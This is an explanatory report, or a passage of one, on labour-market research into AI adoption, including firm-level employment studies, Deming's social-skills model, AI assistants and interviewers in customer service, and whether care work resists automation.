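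Six months later, economists at Denmark's central bank reported a different result in *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026). They used an official survey to identify firms that first used AI in 2023, then measured how far each firm's employment departed from a projection of its 2021–22 growth. Compared with similar firms that didn't use AI, adopters had employment about 6% below the projection after two years and 11% below it by late 2025.

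The employment shortfall came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, and from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. At firms that adopted generative AI, employment in exposed occupations fell about 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. The decline was steepest among young graduates. Large adopters kept their total workforce on trend but moved jobs from exposed to less exposed occupations. Wages did not change in response to adoption.

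Later data explain only part of the disagreement between the two Danish studies. Humlum and Vestergaard's records end in December 2024, when the gap in the central bank's study was already growing but most of it had yet to open. The studies also define adoption differently. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether their employer encouraged chatbot use, while the central bank used firms' own reports of when they started using AI. Early adopters may have reorganised more than employers that only approved of a tool their staff already used.

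The central bank's method also has a weakness, because 2021 and 2022 were years of recovery from the pandemic. If early adopters of AI had been growing unusually fast, they might have fallen below their projected path even without AI. Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the decline, since the same business strategy may have led a firm both to adopt AI and to hire fewer people.

French researchers found reduced hiring but no sign that firms using AI were shrinking. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% drop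 in junior hiring in office jobs. But fewer permanent contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

American evidence on firms that adopt AI is also mixed. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum used online CVs and job adverts covering 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate AI into its work, which misses firms that only buy chatbot subscriptions. AI World reports that junior hiring at the adopters slowed sharply from early 2023 while senior employment kept growing. However, Meng and Chen cite a study which found that firms that adopted the coding assistant GitHub Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers.

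Even if AI caused the entire decline in employment at the Danish firms that adopted it, it would explain only a small part of the wider trend. Bonin and colleagues calculated that about a quarter of the fall in employment in exposed industries came from adopters shrinking more than their competitors. The other three-quarters came from those industries having more shrinking firms in general, whether or not the firms used AI.

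## Whether social and caring work resists automation

Customer service representatives and nursing aides both spend much of their day dealing with people, which draws on the social half of socio-cognitive skills. Since 2022, employment of young customer service workers in the United States has fallen, while employment of nursing aides has held up. LLMs already do much of the information processing that makes up the other half of these skills. If LLMs were poor at dealing with people, occupations that rely on social skills should be safer than other socio-cognitive occupations.

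### Social skill as a lower cost of trade

Deming (2017) makes the best-known economic case for social skills in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, arguing that they help colleagues divide up work. Suppose one developer is better at databases and another at design. They produce more if each does what they are best at and passes the result on, but they lose some of the gain to explanations and misunderstandings. Deming models this exchange of work as trade between two countries, in which better social skills act like lower shipping costs.

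A job in the model is a range of tasks numbered from 0 to 1. Worker 1's advantage over worker 2 is greatest at task 0 and shrinks steadily towards task 1. The parameter $\theta$ measures how much people's productivity varies from task to task. Each worker has a social skill between 0 and 1, and the product of the two, $S=S_1S_2$, is the share of a task's value that survives the trade. For tasks near the middle, neither worker has enough of an advantage to make trading worthwhile, so both do these tasks for themselves. The share of such tasks is

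$$i^H-i^L=\frac{-\ln S}{\theta}$$

| Social skill of each worker | $S$ | $\theta$ | Tasks not traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.67 | 1 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 1 | 21% |
| 0.82 | 0.67 | 2 | 20% |

Workers with more social skill trade more tasks and so specialise more. Specialisation also brings larger gains when $\theta$ is high, which Deming takes to mean that work is varied and has no single best method. Computers that make jobs less routine should therefore raise the return to social skill.

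The model explains why employers pay for social skills, but Deming assumed separately that machines would lack them. His 2015 draft cited the fact that programs continued to fail the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. The published version says that computers "are still very poor at simulating human interaction", which is no longer true.

Under the formula, AI could raise or lower the value of social skills. If AI takes over the predictable tasks, $\theta$ rises and social skills become more valuable. But if a developer can hand the design work to an AI agent instead of a colleague, people trade less with one another and social skills matter less.

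### Employment and pay since 1980

Deming measured how social an occupation is by averaging four O\*NET skills: coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness. The table splits occupations at the median of this measure and of a similar one for mathematics. The last figure is the remainder after adding the other three.

| Type of occupation | Change in share of US employment, 1980–2012 |
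|---|---|
| High social, high maths | +7.2 points |
| High social, low maths | +4.6 points |
| Low social, high maths | −3.3 points |
| Low social, low maths | −8.5 points |

Pay followed a similar pattern. Hourly wages after inflation rose by about 26% in occupations high on both maths and social skills, but by only 5.9% in those high on maths alone. A shortage of mathematically skilled workers should have pushed up pay in the less social technical jobs, so it is unlikely to explain their slow growth. Social occupations still grew strongly when Deming left out management, health care and education.

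Deming also compared two generations of Americans at ages 25 to 33. In the late 1980s and 1990s, people whose social skills were one standard deviation higher were 0.7 percentage points more likely to work full time and, among full-time workers, earned 2.0% more. For the generation that reached those ages between 2004 and 2012, these figures rose to 3.0 points and 3.7%. The wage return to cognitive skill fell from 20.3% to 15.1%, but was still about four times as large as the return to social skill.

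This comparison measures social skill by how outgoing people said they were, which is a poor guide to whether they can calm an angry customer. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes*, found that the increase in returns to social skills was largely among college-educated workers, so the comparison is weak evidence about call-centre staff or care aides, most of whom don't need a degree.

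The employment figures also can't establish that social skills protected workers from automation, because social occupations tend to be non-routine. The correlation between Deming's measures of social skill and routine work is −0.68. Nursing, for example, could have grown because it involves people, because its tasks are hard to program, or because the population was aging.

More recently, technical jobs have not had to be highly social to grow. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) reports that science, technology, engineering and maths jobs rose from 6.5% of US employment in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024, mostly because of computer occupations. Social professional jobs in management, education and health care also kept growing.

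Some social jobs shrank. The number of retail sales workers fell by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023, although persuading customers is a central part of the job. Deming and colleagues think better online retail is the likely cause. Many customers stopped going to shops, much as mobile banking reduced visits to tellers, so sales jobs could disappear without a machine that could persuade people in a shop.

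### Customer service

Customer service involves constant contact with people but is often scripted, so it is useful for separating work that is social from work that is non-routine. Arizona State University's careers page *Customer Service Representatives* gives O\*NET's description of the job as providing "basic or scripted information" in response to routine inquiries. If contact with people were enough to protect an occupation from automation, customer service should be fairly safe.

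Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents at a large software company as it gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, followed each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. The gain was 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents, while the best agents gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. Assisted agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience.

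The skills agents learned from the assistant included social ones. Weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones, customers became politer, and fewer asked to speak to a supervisor. During outages, agents who had used the assistant still worked faster than they had before it was introduced. An LLM can therefore learn some of the tact of good agents from examples and pass it on to others, at least in writing.

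*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found that customer service agents with AI help replied faster and sent a larger share of the messages, while customers wrote less. This continued later in the chat, after the AI assistant's work was done. Customers may have written less because the agent understood them sooner, but writing less doesn't prove that they were satisfied.

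Neither experiment shows whether employers need fewer agents, but other evidence suggests modest cuts so far. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 275 service managers by the research firm Gartner. Only 21% said their organisation had cut human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7%. If all the organisations were the same size and the rest made no cuts, the total reduction would be 3.5%. Individual organisations can make larger cuts. *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company made these layoffs in favour of AI.

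The figures on call centres conflict. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, which it had not done in any earlier quarter since 2009. But Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* reports rapid growth in overseas call centres, and Sellers's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026) reports that outsourcing in the Philippines is still growing. Global employment could be shrinking while offshore work grows if companies are moving the remaining work to cheaper countries, in which case AI is only one reason American agents are losing jobs.

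In *Occupations with the largest job declines*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of customer service representatives will fall gradually, from 2,666,000 in 2025 to 2,524,100 in 2035. That is a 5.3% decline, while total employment is projected to grow 3.5%. The Bureau expects only cashiers and general office clerks to lose more jobs.

### AI as a job interviewer

In customer support, people still sent the replies, but Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested what happens when AI conducts the whole conversation. Working with a recruitment company that was hiring customer service staff in the Philippines, they randomly divided about 70,000 applicants into three groups. Human recruiters interviewed one group, an AI voice agent interviewed another, and applicants in the third chose between them. The agent identified itself as an AI at the start. Both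 followed the same interview guide but could ask their own follow-up questions. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

Of the applicants assigned to the AI interviewer, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person, an increase of 12%. Those assigned to the AI were also 17% more likely to start a job and stay for at least a month. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the extra hires did not lower productivity. They attribute much of the AI's advantage to consistency, since interviews by different recruiters vary for reasons unrelated to the applicant.

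Among applicants who had a choice, 78% chose the AI interviewer. Those assigned to it rated the interview about as highly as those interviewed by people did, although they found the conversation less natural. Of those assigned to the AI, 3.30% reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by people.

About 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and technical faults affected 7% of interviews. Recruiters still had to assess the applicants, and according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, they took about twice as long to review an AI interview as one led by a person. Some of the labour the company saved on interviewing therefore went into reviewing.

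The experiment is strong evidence that AI can manage a structured conversation with a stranger, but much weaker evidence about conversations that depend on trust built up over months or in which the other person doesn't want to cooperate. Jabarian and Henkel cite a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues in which AI was less effective than people at debt-collection calls. They also cite research in which AI changed people's beliefs in conspiracy theories, so AI can sometimes persuade people.

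### Why care work keeps growing

The best employment evidence that social and caring work resists automation comes from health care and personal care. Contact Center Pipeline (2025), a trade magazine, cites government projections for 2024 to 2034 in which health care and social assistance grow because of an ageing population and chronic illness, while customer service shrinks. In these projections, the number of registered nurses grows faster than total US employment, which grows by 3.1%.

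This growth shows strong demand for care, but it doesn't show that the social part of care is what resists automation. An aide who comforts a frightened patient is often washing or lifting the patient at the same time. Robots can do little of a nurse's physical work, even in controlled settings, so the job could resist automation even if an LLM were better at comforting patients. To isolate the social part, researchers would have to compare care that requires touch with care given entirely by phone or text, such as remote counselling.

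Resistance to automation does not guarantee growth either. Deming and colleagues examined five groups of low-paid service jobs, all of which stalled in the early 2010s. By 2024, only health support, which includes home care aides, was well above its level twenty years earlier. The group containing barbers, fitness instructors and childcare workers had only partly recovered from the pandemic, although machines still could not cut hair or look after toddlers. Deming and colleagues attribute the weak growth mainly to rising wages for low-paid work and a shortage of workers.

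People want more health care as they get richer. Deming and colleagues therefore think productivity gains are unlikely to reduce employment much in health care or education, though they did in farming. If AI took over nurses' record-keeping, for instance, a hospital might use the time to treat more patients instead of employing fewer nurses.

### Work that people don't want machines to do

People may keep a job because machines can't do it, because customers want a person, or because the law requires one. Employment figures look the same in all three cases, but better technology removes the first protection without necessarily affecting the other two.

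Experiments can separate an AI's ability to do a job from people's preference for a human. In the interview study, random assignment showed how well the AI interviewed, and the group given a choice showed which interviewer applicants preferred, though some may have picked the AI because it could interview them sooner. A cleaner test would show everyone the same text and tell half of the participants that a person wrote it. If that half responded better, the obstacle would be preference, and a better model wouldn't remove it.

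The support-agent study comes close to half of this test, because human agents gave customers suggestions written by AI. The suggestions worked well, so wording was not the main obstacle, though the agents could correct bad ones. The debt-collection result is harder to interpret, because the AI may have argued badly or debtors may feel less bound by a promise to a machine. Having human callers read out the AI's words would help distinguish these explanations.

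Low take-up isn't enough to show that people object to AI. In *Better Together* (2025), another experiment on recruitment, only about 25% of applicants invited to an AI interview completed it, but the interview took 30 to 40 minutes and there was no equally long interview with a person for comparison. In surveys, people say they don't want robots in hospitals or schools, but they give up nothing by saying so, and their answers don't show what they would do if a human carer were expensive or unavailable.

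A preference for people protects jobs only if customers will pay the difference in price. Suppose a human tutor charges $30 an hour and an equally good AI tutor costs $20. Suppose also that the extra amount customers would pay for a person is spread evenly between nothing and $40. Three-quarters would pay the extra $10 and choose the human. If the AI's price fell to $2, only 30% would pay the extra $28.

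It also matters who chooses between a person and a machine. A parent can insist on a human tutor, but someone calling an airline usually gets whatever service the airline has chosen. The caller's preference protects the agent's job only if enough dissatisfied customers switch airlines. In health care, an insurer or public health service often pays, and it may value human contact less than the patient does.

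Legal protection depends on legislators rather than customers. In 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy but allowed licensed therapists to use it for administrative work. Such a law can preserve the therapist's job even if patients would accept a chatbot. As with lawyers, however, it doesn't determine how many therapists clinics employ. Comparing employment in states with and without such laws would show how much work they protect.
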